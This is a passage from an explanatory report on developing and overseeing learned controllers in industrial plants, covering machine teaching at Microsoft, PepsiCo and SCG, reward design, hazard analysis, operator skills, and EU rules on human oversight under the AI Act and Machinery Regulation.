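Kence Anderson, who worked on machine teaching at Microsoft, explains the method in an undated white paper, *Teaching intelligence*, using the example of a mine's rock crusher. When the rocks are large and hard, it is best to fill the crusher to the top because the packed rocks press on one another and break, though they pass through slowly. With smaller, softer rocks, a crusher that is two-thirds to three-quarters full exerts less force but handles more tonnes per hour.

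An engineer who teaches this task defines three skills: running the crusher full, running it partly full, and choosing between the two. A separate network learns each skill by reinforcement learning. The engineer gives each skill a goal and limits, such as crushing the most tonnes per hour without overloading the motor. The engineer also sets the order of the lessons, which might start with rocks of one size, then move to mixtures and later to sudden changes, and judges the result in a simulator. According to Microsoft, engineers using Bonsai could assemble the skills from blocks on a screen and examine the actions and the state of the process in each practice run.

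Splitting up the task also helps whoever supervises the crusher later, because the controller can show which skill it is using. An operator who sees it filling the crusher to the top while small, soft rocks arrive has reason to suspect a fault. But each skill is still a neural network, so the operator can't check its individual commands as they could with a readable policy.

Anderson interviewed expert engineers at the petrochemical company SCG and designed a reactor controller around the two skills that every operator there learns. The controller was trained with different raw materials and catalysts. One of SCG's engineers told Microsoft that the company's own team "actually did the coding and contributed a lot". Anderson reports that the time needed to calibrate the reactor's simulation fell from six months to two weeks. This is a large saving in engineering work, but it doesn't measure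 how well the controller runs the reactor.

### Corn puffs at PepsiCo

PepsiCo tried machine teaching on an extruder, which forces moist cornmeal through a small opening so that it puffs up. Operators used to take a few puffs from the line at intervals, check their shape and density, and adjust the extruder if needed. Microsoft's December 2020 blog post *More perfect Cheetos* describes a learned controller that gets almost continuous measurements from a camera system. The controller can recommend an adjustment for the operator to approve or make the adjustment itself.

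PepsiCo's engineers and expert operators supplied knowledge for the simulator and gave feedback while the controller learned. The simulator ran a day of production in 30 seconds, so the controller could practice a year of production in about three hours. *How PepsiCo makes the perfect Cheetos with the help of Autonomous AI*, by Fractal, an AI company that worked with PepsiCo, adds that the simulator was a neural network trained on records of regular production. The process experts and operators helped define the reward, and the developers adjusted it after a series of tests.

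Records of regular production are mostly of good puffs, so a controller can learn little from them about correcting a bad batch. PepsiCo therefore made bad puffs on purpose at its test plant in Plano, Texas, so that the controller could learn to bring the product back within specification. Someone had to know which faults to create and how to do so without damaging the extruder.

According to Anderson, chemical and mechanical engineers designed the controller, not AI experts without industrial experience. AI specialists have a larger role in the other accounts. According to Microsoft's post, developers programmed the system and built the simulation from what the operators and engineers told them, while Fractal credits its own AI experts with the simulator. The project is therefore an example of close cooperation, but hardly of process engineers building a controller alone.

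Microsoft reports that in early results the controller kept the quality steady when the cornmeal changed, but gives no figures for yield, waste or operators' interventions. Anderson writes that Microsoft and its partner Neal Analytics "built and certified" the controller as a medium expert operator, so the developers certified their own system. He doesn't describe the test. In 2020 PepsiCo planned to move the system to a production plant. Fractal (2024) describes an agent that adjusts the extruder in real time once deployed, and warns that extruders of the same make and model differ slightly and change with age. A controller that works in Plano may therefore need retraining elsewhere.

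### The end of Project Bonsai

In February 2023, Microsoft reportedly laid off a team of about 100 people (Mackie, *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team*, 2023). Most of them had come from Bonsai, including its two founders, according to Blockworks (2023). In October 2023, OnMSFT reported that Microsoft was discontinuing Bonsai itself (*Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs*, 2023).

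An unnamed source attributed the layoffs to a preference for projects that earn money sooner, and OnMSFT attributed the closure to Microsoft's growing focus on its partnership with OpenAI. Neither explanation concerns the quality of the controllers, so the closure is weak evidence against machine teaching.

Anderson now sells a successor to the service, a platform on which engineers train teams of learned components. His company was formerly called Composabl and is now AMESA, according to AI Directory. In Pulse 2.0's interview *AMESA*, he claims more than 200 production deployments at companies such as Shell and PepsiCo. He was still promoting machine teaching in a December 2025 commentary for Fortune. The method has therefore outlived the service, but most public information about its success comes from people who sell it.

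### Choosing the problem and the data

An invented example can show where a process expert's knowledge matters. A factory wants a learned policy to set the air temperature and belt speed of a gas-heated oven that dries corn puffs after they leave the extruder. The oven has to bring the puffs from 8 percent moisture to between 1 and 2 percent, because wetter puffs go soft in the bag and drier ones taste burnt.

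The moisture of the finished puffs varies more than it should, and the process engineer knows that a worn valve in the extruder's water supply causes most of the variation. A data scientist who doesn't know this may see a good task for reinforcement learning. Replacing the valve solves the problem and costs less than developing a policy. A policy would only hide the wear, as the PID loop hid the scale in the water tank's valve.

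If a learned policy is still worthwhile after the repair, the team needs data. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to show that a learned component is safe enough, that the data express what the component is supposed to do. A mistake in the data is therefore a mistake in the specification. For example, the oven's records give a time for each laboratory moisture measurement. Operators know that this is when the technician typed in the result, 20 minutes after taking the sample. A data scientist who doesn't know this will match each measurement with the wrong oven settings.

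Labels need similar care. Someone who has never worked on the line may mark every dark puff as burnt, even though one recipe is always dark, and the model will then learn to reject good product. Experts don't have time to label thousands of pictures. With active learning, they label only the pictures the model selects as most useful for its training, often those it is least certain about. *Human-centric artificial intelligence architecture for industry 5.0 applications* (2022) mentions the use of active learning in inspecting printed company logos, but describes applied research on it in manufacturing as scarce.

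### A reward that counts energy but not quality

Management wants the oven to use less gas. Suppose that the policy handles 1,000 kilograms of puffs per hour, may set the air between 130 and 160°C, and receives the reward

R = −E − λW

for each hour, where E is the energy in kilowatt-hours and W is the weight of rejected puffs in kilograms. The number λ (lambda) determines how many kilowatt-hours the team would spend to save one kilogram of product. The table compares three choices of λ at a constant belt speed.

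| Air temperature | Energy (kWh) | Rejected puffs (kg) | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130°C | 78 | 400 | **−78** | −118 | −4,078 |
| 140°C | 88 | 60 | −88 | **−94** | −688 |
| 150°C | 100 | 10 | −100 | −101 | **−200** |
| 160°C | 114 | 30 | −114 | −117 | −414 |

If the reward counts only energy, λ is zero and the policy sets the temperature to 130°C. Compared with 150°C, this saves 22 kilowatt-hours every hour but spoils another 390 kilograms of puffs. If energy costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and puffs cost 1 euro per kilogram, the factory saves €2.20 an hour and loses €390. Without the operating limit, the policy would turn the burner off, because using no energy earns the maximum reward of zero.

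Giving the quality term too little weight causes a less obvious problem. With λ at 0.1, the policy chooses 140°C and the factory rejects 6 percent of its puffs instead of 1 percent, an increase that could be mistaken for a temporary problem. At the prices above, λ should be 10, and the policy then chooses 150°C. A data scientist can calculate λ, but somebody at the factory has to supply the cost of a rejected kilogram, including disposal and late deliveries.

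Even a well-weighted reward fails if it relies on the wrong measurement. The moisture sensor above the belt may measure only the surface of the puffs. Training could then produce a policy that uses very hot air and a fast belt, which dry the surface but leave the middle wet. The puffs would pass the sensor check and turn soft in the shop two weeks later. A process engineer can foresee this and ask for laboratory tests on ground puffs.

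Anderson describes a real case of a badly chosen reward. A robot arm learning to stack blocks kept folding in on itself, so a researcher rewarded it for keeping the block away from its shoulder and penalised it for bringing the block closer. After more practice, the arm drew the block back, incurring the penalty, and then threw it. The researcher had wanted the wrist to stay away from the shoulder, and rewarding that instead ended the throwing. Expertise had not prevented the mistake, but somebody who knew what the movement should look like noticed it when the arm acted on the reward.

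### Simulator, hazards and tests

Ovens heat up slowly because of their heavy walls. If the simulator ignores the walls, the simulated corn puffs might respond to a new temperature after 2 minutes when the real ones take 6. A policy that has learned to raise the temperature by 3°C per minute until the puffs respond will overshoot by 6°C in the simulator and 18°C in the factory. An operator who has started the real oven from cold can spot this error by watching a simulated start-up. The process engineer can also say which properties vary, and by how much, so that training covers conditions such as damp air, dry corn and a weak burner.

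Before the policy controls the oven, a team has to consider how it could hurt somebody. In a common form of hazard analysis, engineers ask what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure in the plant were too high, too low or absent. They can ask the same about each command from a learned policy. Crumbs and oil collect in the oven's exhaust duct and can catch fire if the air is hot and the fan is slow. The training data contain no fires, and they may include several safe hours at 175°C that operators ran just after the duct had been cleaned. A data scientist who takes the highest recorded temperature as the operating limit would permit 175°C with a dirty duct.

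AMLAS, a method published by the University of York in 2021, starts safety work before data collection. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole system and work out what the learned component must do to control them. At each later stage, they collect evidence and use it in a written argument that others can examine. In an industrial oven, for example, they might turn "the duct must not catch fire" into "never command more than 150°C when the fan runs below 80 percent", but only someone who knows the duct can judge whether those numbers are right.

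Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety, which Yokogawa says it applied at Yokkaichi, make a similar connection through three levels of quality. Quality in use concerns what the whole system achieves, such as producing dry puffs without fires. External quality concerns the output of the learned component, such as a moisture prediction accurate to within 0.3 percentage points. Internal quality concerns the data, the training and the software, including whether the records cover every recipe and season. Although a data scientist can measure the prediction error, the process engineer has to decide whether the oven can tolerate an error of 0.3 points.

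Ashmore and colleagues recommend testing a model on data that the team collected independently of the training data. The test data may include deliberately chosen cases. If the belt stops with puffs in the oven during 1 hour in 500, a random sample of 1,000 hours contains about two such hours, and a model that fails in both still scores 99.8 percent. Operators can name situations that the test should include however rare they are, such as a stopped belt, a change of recipe or the first hour after cleaning. The engineers at Yokkaichi likewise checked their policy against records of past problems.

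### Commissioning, retraining and withdrawal

During commissioning, the policy might spend a few weeks only recommending settings. If the factory makes the same recipe throughout and the weather is mild, the trial will show little. The process engineer can arrange a recipe change and a batch of damp corn, and have the crew practise the fallback while everyone is watching. The engineer also knows which of these tests the oven can stand.

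Once the policy is in service, the runtime monitor may report that the puffs entering the oven have become wetter. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies on monitoring in many fields, explains why such an alert is hard to interpret. In its example, younger customers suddenly visit an online shop less often. The cause may be a harmless advertising campaign, a competitor's sale that calls for retraining, or a data fault that needs repair.

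The oven's alert also has several possible causes. The corn may be damp, in which case the policy can probably handle it. The extruder's die may have worn and started producing thicker puffs, in which case the factory needs a new die or a new model. Or steam may have fogged the sensor, in which case somebody should wipe it. The statistics can look the same in all three cases, but an operator can inspect the equipment in person. Leest and colleagues also note that engineers often record their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so this knowledge may be lost when an engineer leaves.

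Someone has to decide which new data to trust when a model is retrained. If the data scientist simply adds the last three months, the model will be trained to treat the weeks with the fogged sensor as normal. A better model can also surprise people who have learned the old one's weaknesses. Krause, Paulheim and colleagues (2024), in *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs*, cite earlier research in which updates improved an AI system's own performance but worsened the joint performance of person and system. Operators who know that the old policy reacts badly to damp corn may keep correcting the new one even though it no longer needs correction.

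Withdrawing a component gets less attention. Ashmore and colleagues divide a component's life into data management, model learning, verification and deployment, without a separate stage for taking it out of service. On the oven, the engineer may have widened the temperature limits to suit the policy, and the PID loops may still have their settings from before the burner was replaced. If the factory switches the policy off without correcting both, the PID loops it falls back on will run with the wrong limits and tuning. A supplier can also force a factory to consider withdrawal, as customers of Project Bonsai discovered. A factory that can't retrain its model elsewhere has to know when the existing one is no longer good enough.

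### Tools for people who don't program

Several research projects aim to let process experts build models themselves. As Alberti, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI Lifecycle Zero-Touch Orchestration within the Edge-to-Cloud Continuum for Industry 5.0*, the European project knowlEdge developed a platform that lets them train, test and evaluate models before production and recommends suitable ones.

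*Digital Assistance Systems to Implement Machine Learning in Manufacturing* (Rosemeyer, Pinzone and Metternich, 2024) reviewed 29 papers on such tools. Most of the tools were for monitoring machines, energy use or wear, or for detecting anomalies. Six tools still required advanced knowledge of machine learning, 17 required some, and 6 required little. Only 5 of the papers offered any ideas for helping users learn how the methods work, so users of the other tools might obtain a model they cannot judge.

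The tests were also limited. The reviewers counted 5 tools tried in a factory, 19 tried on public data or in a training factory, and 5 not tested at all. The intended users took part in only 4 of the 29 cases. (The review describes one more example in each group than it counts.) One of the tests with intended users involved a single user, and in another the developers apparently gave the users a lot of help. Rosemeyer and colleagues also found that most papers assumed suitable data were already available, in which case the user would not have to deal with the mistimed laboratory samples.

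Their search left out papers with "safety", "chemical" or "process industry" in the title or abstract. The results therefore apply mainly to workshops and assembly lines and can't show how well such tools work in a chemical plant.

### How strong is the case for early involvement?

There is little basis for estimating how many faults or how much waste process experts prevent when they help develop a learned controller. A fair test would have two teams build a controller for the same process, one with process experts and one without, and then expose both controllers to the same faults. Neither the PepsiCo nor the SCG account describes such a comparison. The Trane tests come closer, because cooling specialists helped the engineers identify models that predicted well but for the wrong reasons. But those tests compared the finished controller with conventional rules, not with a learned controller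 built without the specialists.

The examples show how a lack of plant knowledge can lead to particular mistakes, many of which are cheaper to correct before commissioning. It is less certain whether a factory can get the knowledge it needs. If the oven project takes a process engineer one day a week for a year, the engineer has about 50 fewer days to repair or improve anything else. Some of the work has to be repeated for the next oven.

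Experts also can't always put what they know into words. Anderson mentions cement kilns, where operators judge the process by the shape and colour of the flame and the haze in the air. He lists the difficulty of obtaining rules from experts as a weakness of older AI systems. Machine teaching requires less of experts, who only have to name the skills and recognise a good result. The facility managers at the Trane sites likewise found it easier to judge a situation they saw than to list every unacceptable one. Showing experts simulated cases should therefore reveal more of what they know than interviewing them, provided that somebody thinks to simulate the important cases.

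Some of what experts teach will be wrong or out of date. For example, an engineer may insist on running a belt slowly because an earlier belt used to tear. Dividing a task into familiar skills can also exclude better solutions. At Yokkaichi, the policy moved two valves in ways the operators had not thought of, and a controller taught to copy their habits might never have tried this. The risk is greatest when one person defines the reward, the limits and the tests, since the same misunderstanding can then affect all three. Having a second engineer write the tests without seeing the reward would be an easy precaution.

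Many factories buy machines that already contain a learned model, and the supplier may refuse to explain it, as one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees found. The buyer's process engineer then has no influence on the training data or the reward. The engineer can still write acceptance tests, set operating limits outside the model, and insist that the supplier announce every new version.

Krause and colleagues make the more basic objection that shaping a system only during its design is too inflexible, because production conditions depart from the engineers' assumptions. They call for "late shaping", in which people supply context, help judge whether the system is still trustworthy, and trigger updates while it is in use. This is a good argument for keeping the experts involved after commissioning, but a weaker one against involving them early, because someone who helped choose the oven's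 data and limits will find it easier to recognise when those no longer fit.

### What operators get to decide

Operators can contribute knowledge without having any say in how a company uses it. A Business Standard column from July 2026 describes ACG, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai that makes more than 5,000 products on equipment over sixty years old. Operators used to set up the machines from experience, with inconsistent results. Models trained on more than two years of records now recommend the initial settings. Operators enter these settings and refine the models based on the results. According to a World Economic Forum report quoted in the column, people in industry now mainly make higher-level decisions, such as what a system should optimise for. The column doesn't mention ACG's operators making such decisions or having a say in whether to introduce the models, though it does state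 that factories will need fewer workers.

Operators have a reason to keep some of their knowledge to themselves. A project manager at Neal Analytics said that PepsiCo's system could "encapsulate the knowledge and skill of the best operators" and apply it at other sites. An operator who hears this may wonder what will happen to the people who work at those sites. If he then doesn't mention the tricks that make him good at the job, the model learns from an incomplete account, and the data scientist has no way to notice.

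Operators might be more willing to share what they know if they had real decisions to make, though none of these accounts includes a test of this. For the oven, they could decide how early an alarm should sound, what the screen shows when the policy changes the belt speed, and whether the trial has covered enough recipes for the policy to start setting the temperature itself. They have good reason to take these decisions seriously, because they will have to take over when the belt stops with a full load inside.

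## What law and official guidance require supervisors to know

An operator who has to take over from a learned component needs to know more than how to switch it off. Official texts from the past three years describe parts of this knowledge. Some are guidance for plant owners, others are binding on manufacturers or employers, and several of the binding rules do not apply yet.

### Guidance from nine agencies

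On 3 December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises the owners of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants, and has no legal force.

The agencies warn of skill gaps and skill erosion. Staff with a skill gap may misread an AI system's output and act wrongly, or be unable to find the fault when the system malfunctions. Skill erosion means that people lose the manual skills they need when the system is down. The agencies recommend training in the basics of AI and in threat modelling (working out how somebody could attack or misuse the system). Staff should also learn to check outputs against an independent source, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, if a model classifies a pump's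 bearing as healthy, a technician can look at the vibration reading or listen to the pump.

Plants should have written procedures for normal operation, interventions and incidents, so that people know their roles. With such a procedure, the operators at Yokkaichi might not have needed to telephone to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI.

The agencies also want owners to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of faults, raises a false alarm in 1 percent of faultless hours, and monitors a machine that has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours it detects 9 of the 10 faults and raises about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 12 is real, although the detector's figures look good. Operators who don't know this may shut down the machine too often at first and later ignore the alarm.

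The agencies advise plant owners to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays, and because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Baum and Laux would count a person as in the loop only if nothing happens without that person's contribution, which would rule out the policy at Yokkaichi. But the agencies also mention adding "human-in-the-loop intervention points" through safety thresholds or readings from other sensors, and a policy with operating limits and alarms might satisfy that. A plant owner can't tell from the text which arrangement the agencies would accept. They are clearer that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants.

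Buyers should use their contracts to find out what AI a product contains, where the supplier hosts the model and which software components it uses. The supplier should tell buyers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and buyers should be able to switch off AI features.

Every AI-enabled process should have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how far the AI system's performance can fall before the fallback takes over, and their incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the system.

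CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators ask for explanations of AI outputs, but they also call it "an open question" whether explanation tools would be adequate in plants. Training operators to read these explanations therefore can't replace training them to check the plant itself. The principles set no minimum number of training hours and require no test for operators.

### When an industrial component is high-risk

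The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. An industrial component can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, a component is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. A component can also be high-risk under Annex III, whose list includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

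The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance, automates a task or checks quality does not qualify if these uses are unrelated to safety. Under a further paragraph, however, such AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't rule this out just by calling its product an optimiser.

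The water tank shows how hard it can be to decide whether a policy is a safety component. If the policy fails, the float switch shuts the inlet and nobody gets hurt. If the tank held acid and had no float switch, the same failure could injure someone, and the policy would be a safety component. If the tank held acid and had a float switch, the answer would depend on whether one judges the failure with the switch working or without it, and the new definition does not specify which.

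In the European Union, machines have their own product law, the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023). The table gives the likely result for five learned components.

| Learned component | Likely class | Main source of oversight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that rejects badly filled food packets | Not high-risk | AI literacy duty |
| Policy that controls the water tank, with a float switch | Usually not high-risk | AI literacy duty |
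| Camera that stops a press when a hand comes near | High-risk if it needs third-party assessment | Machinery Regulation |
| Model that keeps a chemical vessel below its pressure limit | High-risk if the vessel needs third-party assessment | AI Act |
| Model that prevents dangerous pressure in a public water main | High-risk | AI Act |

The rules for the vessel and the press differ because the Omnibus gave machinery a separate route and left pressure equipment directly under the AI Act. A chemical plant may contain both kinds of equipment, so its engineers may have to deal with two sets of rules for similar software.

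### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act obliges the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market under its name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

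- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

On a press, the last item may mean a red button. On a distillation column, the liquid keeps boiling after the policy is stopped, and reaching a safe state may require a person to start adjusting two valves. Reversing an output also has limits, because closing a valve again does not separate liquids that have already mixed.

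Awareness of automation bias is the weakest safeguard among the items Article 14 lists. In the Berlin experiments, a warning alone protected students less than practice with an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis. A provider could meet the wording of Article 14 by putting a notice in the manual, but a plant that wants overseers to resist wrong advice has to let them practise dealing with it.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the task. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend use and inform the provider if the system may present a risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system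 into use at the workplace.

Authority may be harder to provide than training. The operators at Yokkaichi could stop the AI but asked before doing so. An employer who wants operators to use their authority should tell them in writing that they may stop the system if they suspect a problem, and should not count a false alarm against them. Support includes time, because an operator who oversees six columns may be competent to judge each one but too busy to do so.

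The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which also covers providers and deployers of ordinary AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, considering people's technical knowledge, experience and training and the context in which they use the system. Under the new text, companies need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", so a factory can comply without checking whether its operators learned anything.

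### Machines with learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation applies mainly to manufacturers. Its strictest class includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers of these products must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to assess products. The notified body examines a sample of the design, inspects a single machine, or approves the manufacturer's quality system. If a machine has a built-in learned safety system, only that system needs this assessment.

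The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports that the term has caused considerable debate and covers more than many technologists might assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only models that keep learning in the machine, which would exclude a network that stays fixed until a technician changes the memory card, like the one in the Siemens module. On a wide reading, it also covers fixed networks because their behaviour came from training.

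The camera that stops a press is still a device that detects people, even if its network is fixed and the narrow reading is right. For this second class, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards recognised in law) that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation for occupational safety, says that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation. The manufacturer may therefore need a notified body on either reading for now.

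Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and space of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded. These data must remain available for a year, and records of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years.

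The regulation requires these records only so that the manufacturer can prove to a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. This rule gives a process engineer investigating a near miss no right to see them, so the purchase contract should provide for access.

The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. At the Trane sites, people had to be able to revise operating limits after the controller surprised them, but for a learned safety function, such a revision is the manufacturer's responsibility. A factory that retrains such a function itself may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not foresee the change, and the change increases the risk and makes further protective devices necessary.

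The ergonomics requirements, which have received less attention, bear directly on oversight. Designers must reduce fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible, and one of the principles they must consider is to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This principle is consistent with Bainbridge's work, and a manufacturer who relies on an operator watching a screen for eight hours would have difficulty reconciling that with it. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should also communicate comprehensibly what it is going to do and why. Operators can then check these forecasts against what the machine does.

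### What changed for machinery in 2026

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would both have applied to a learned safety component in a machine. The Omnibus therefore moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. As EUROGIP explains, a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two, but the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

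The delegated acts must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious-incident reporting. Article 26 is not on the list, so although the manufacturer of the press will have to make oversight possible, the factory will have no duty under the AI Act to choose a competent overseer. Read literally, the new text also exempts such high-risk systems from the literacy duty, which still applies to the camera that checks food packets.

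An older law on work equipment, Directive 2009/104/EC, narrows the gap in practice by requiring employers to give workers adequate training in using their machines and in the risks involved. But the directive does not mention automation bias or the authority to override an AI system, so employers have to work out what training is adequate for a learned component.

Four European machinery industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the rules on self-evolving safety functions until at least 24 months after official guidance had clarified them, according to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, a page from IBF Solutions, which sells product compliance software. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that a delay would create more uncertainty and leave more machines in breach of the rules. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without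 giving a reason, but continued to ask for a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty, in its weaker form since July 2026 |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, in place of the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for the listed uses, such as safety components in water supply |
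| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for safety components of products such as pressure equipment; latest date for the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Omnibus delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, and if one unit is on the market before those dates, the supplier can keep selling the same model. The text does not say whether retraining counts as a change of design. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper, the Machinery Regulation and the part of the Omnibus that amends it also apply in Northern Ireland.

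### Skills by role

None of these texts specifies which people in a plant need which knowledge. IEC 61511, a standard for conventional safety systems in the process industries, offers a starting point. It requires companies to consider each person's knowledge of the process, the technology, the sensors and the consequences of a failure, and to assess competence periodically. The table applies this approach to learned components. The gaps in its last column are judgements based on the plants and experiments described so far, because no survey has measured them by role.

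| Role | What the person must know | How to test it | Who usually lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | How the plant and the component normally behave; a second way to check each important reading; how to run the fallback | Simulated shifts with hidden faults and with unusual but correct actions | Operators hired after the automation |
| Process engineer | Which conditions the training covered; the reason for each operating limit; what the interlocks do not protect against | Describe several changes to the plant and ask which of them require new limits or retraining | Engineers who joined after commissioning or whose supplier keeps the model secret |
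| Control engineer | Worst-case run time; how control passes to the fallback; which sensors the component, fallback and interlocks share | Ask for a prediction of what happens when a signal fails, then disconnect it on a test rig | Programmers who install a supplied model as a ready-made function |
| Maintenance technician | Which instruments feed the component; how a repair or replacement changes their readings; whom to tell | Hide a calibration error in an instrument and see whether the technician finds and reports it | Outside contractors, and technicians who have never heard of the component |
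| Data scientist | How each reading arises; which states are physically impossible; which periods in the records are faulty | Mix faulty periods into plant records and ask for a list of what to exclude | Data scientists who know the plant only from its records |

The operator's test has to include correct actions by the policy as well as faults. If 10 of 20 simulated shifts contain a fault, an operator who stops the policy every time will catch all 10 without showing any ability to tell faults from correct actions. The plant should therefore count needless takeovers as well as missed faults.

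Small tests also give only weak evidence of an operator's skill. An operator who catches all 10 faults in a test could still miss as many as 26 percent in the long run, at 95 percent confidence. If five equally skilled operators together catch 50 faults out of 50, that limit falls to about 6 percent. Few plants can spare the simulator time to certify one person to that level, but they can find out which kinds of fault the crew as a whole misses.

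### A night shift with a drifting sensor

Suppose the policy for the water tank uses two instruments, a level sensor above the water and a pressure sensor at the bottom. The two always agreed in training. At 22:00 the level sensor begins to drift, reading a further 1 centimetre too low every hour. The policy relies mainly on this sensor, so it lets the water rise while the screen shows the usual 1.50 metres.

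By 03:00 the water stands at 1.55 metres. The pressure at the bottom is 15.2 kilopascals instead of 14.7, a combination that the policy's training did not include. The policy starts to swing the valve by 4 percent in either direction every 20 seconds. The level moves by less than half a centimetre, so no alarm sounds.

The level reading alone shows nothing wrong, but an operator who also knows how the valve normally moves will notice the swings and can look for a second way to check the level. A metre of water produces about 9.8 kilopascals of pressure, so 15.2 kilopascals means the water is 1.55 metres deep, which a dipstick would confirm.

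Switching to the PID loop is the obvious next step, but it can mislead the operator. The valve steadies because the loop uses only the level sensor, so the disagreement between the sensors doesn't affect it. The operator may then conclude that the policy was at fault and stop looking while the water continues to rise. Someone who knows what the fallback depends on will set the valve by hand, or connect the loop to the pressure sensor if the design allows it, and call the technician.

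The control engineer should have known about the shared sensor beforehand. The simple backup controller from the Simplex design takes over when the level sensor reads 1.80 metres, which allows for a sensor error of 5 centimetres. If nobody repaired the sensor, the error would reach 8 centimetres by 06:00, and the backup would take over only at a true level of 1.88 metres. In the worst surge, the water would then rise another 4.9 centimetres, and the float switch at 1.90 metres would stop production. An alarm set to sound when the two sensors differ by 3 centimetres would have alerted the operator at 01:00.

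The technician finds moisture in the sensor's connector at 04:00. The repair takes ten minutes, but the technician also has to tell the others when the drift began and whether the repaired sensor behaves exactly as before. The process engineer then decides whether the extra water mattered. It was only 100 litres, or 10 seconds of normal flow, though the same error could spoil a product in a reactor. The engineer should also keep the policy out of service until somebody has tested it with sensors that give conflicting readings.

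The data scientist is responsible for that test and for excluding the six hours of faulty readings from the next round of training. If those readings were included, the new policy might learn that a low level reading with a high pressure is normal. It would then stop swinging the valve, which was the operator's only sign of trouble.

Each person in this example knows one part of the explanation, and general training in how neural networks work would not have taught any of those parts. Yet the policy is probably not high-risk, because the float switch prevents harm. In the EU, the factory's only duty on staff knowledge under the AI Act would be to support the AI literacy of its staff.

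### Attendance and ability

The Omnibus relaxes the literacy duty on the grounds that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators mention data on the burden but cite no measurement of what workers know about AI, so they did not show whether the old duty had improved anyone's skills. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

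A small machine shop can reasonably object to a general AI course, because its operators need to know how their own thermal correction fails, and a lecture on language models would not help them with that. The new Article 4 lets the shop choose more useful training, such as measuring a test part after every cold start and comparing the result with the correction. It also allows the shop to only show a video and record who attended.

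### Does the law assign an impossible task?

Leins and Kaspersen's doubts about the human on the loop also apply to Article 14. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't require anyone to show that people in that role can do it. A company can appoint an overseer, keep a certificate of training and blame that person after an accident. The 2025 guidance says that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety". Without evidence that an operator could have noticed the fault, this principle may put responsibility on the person with the least influence over the design.

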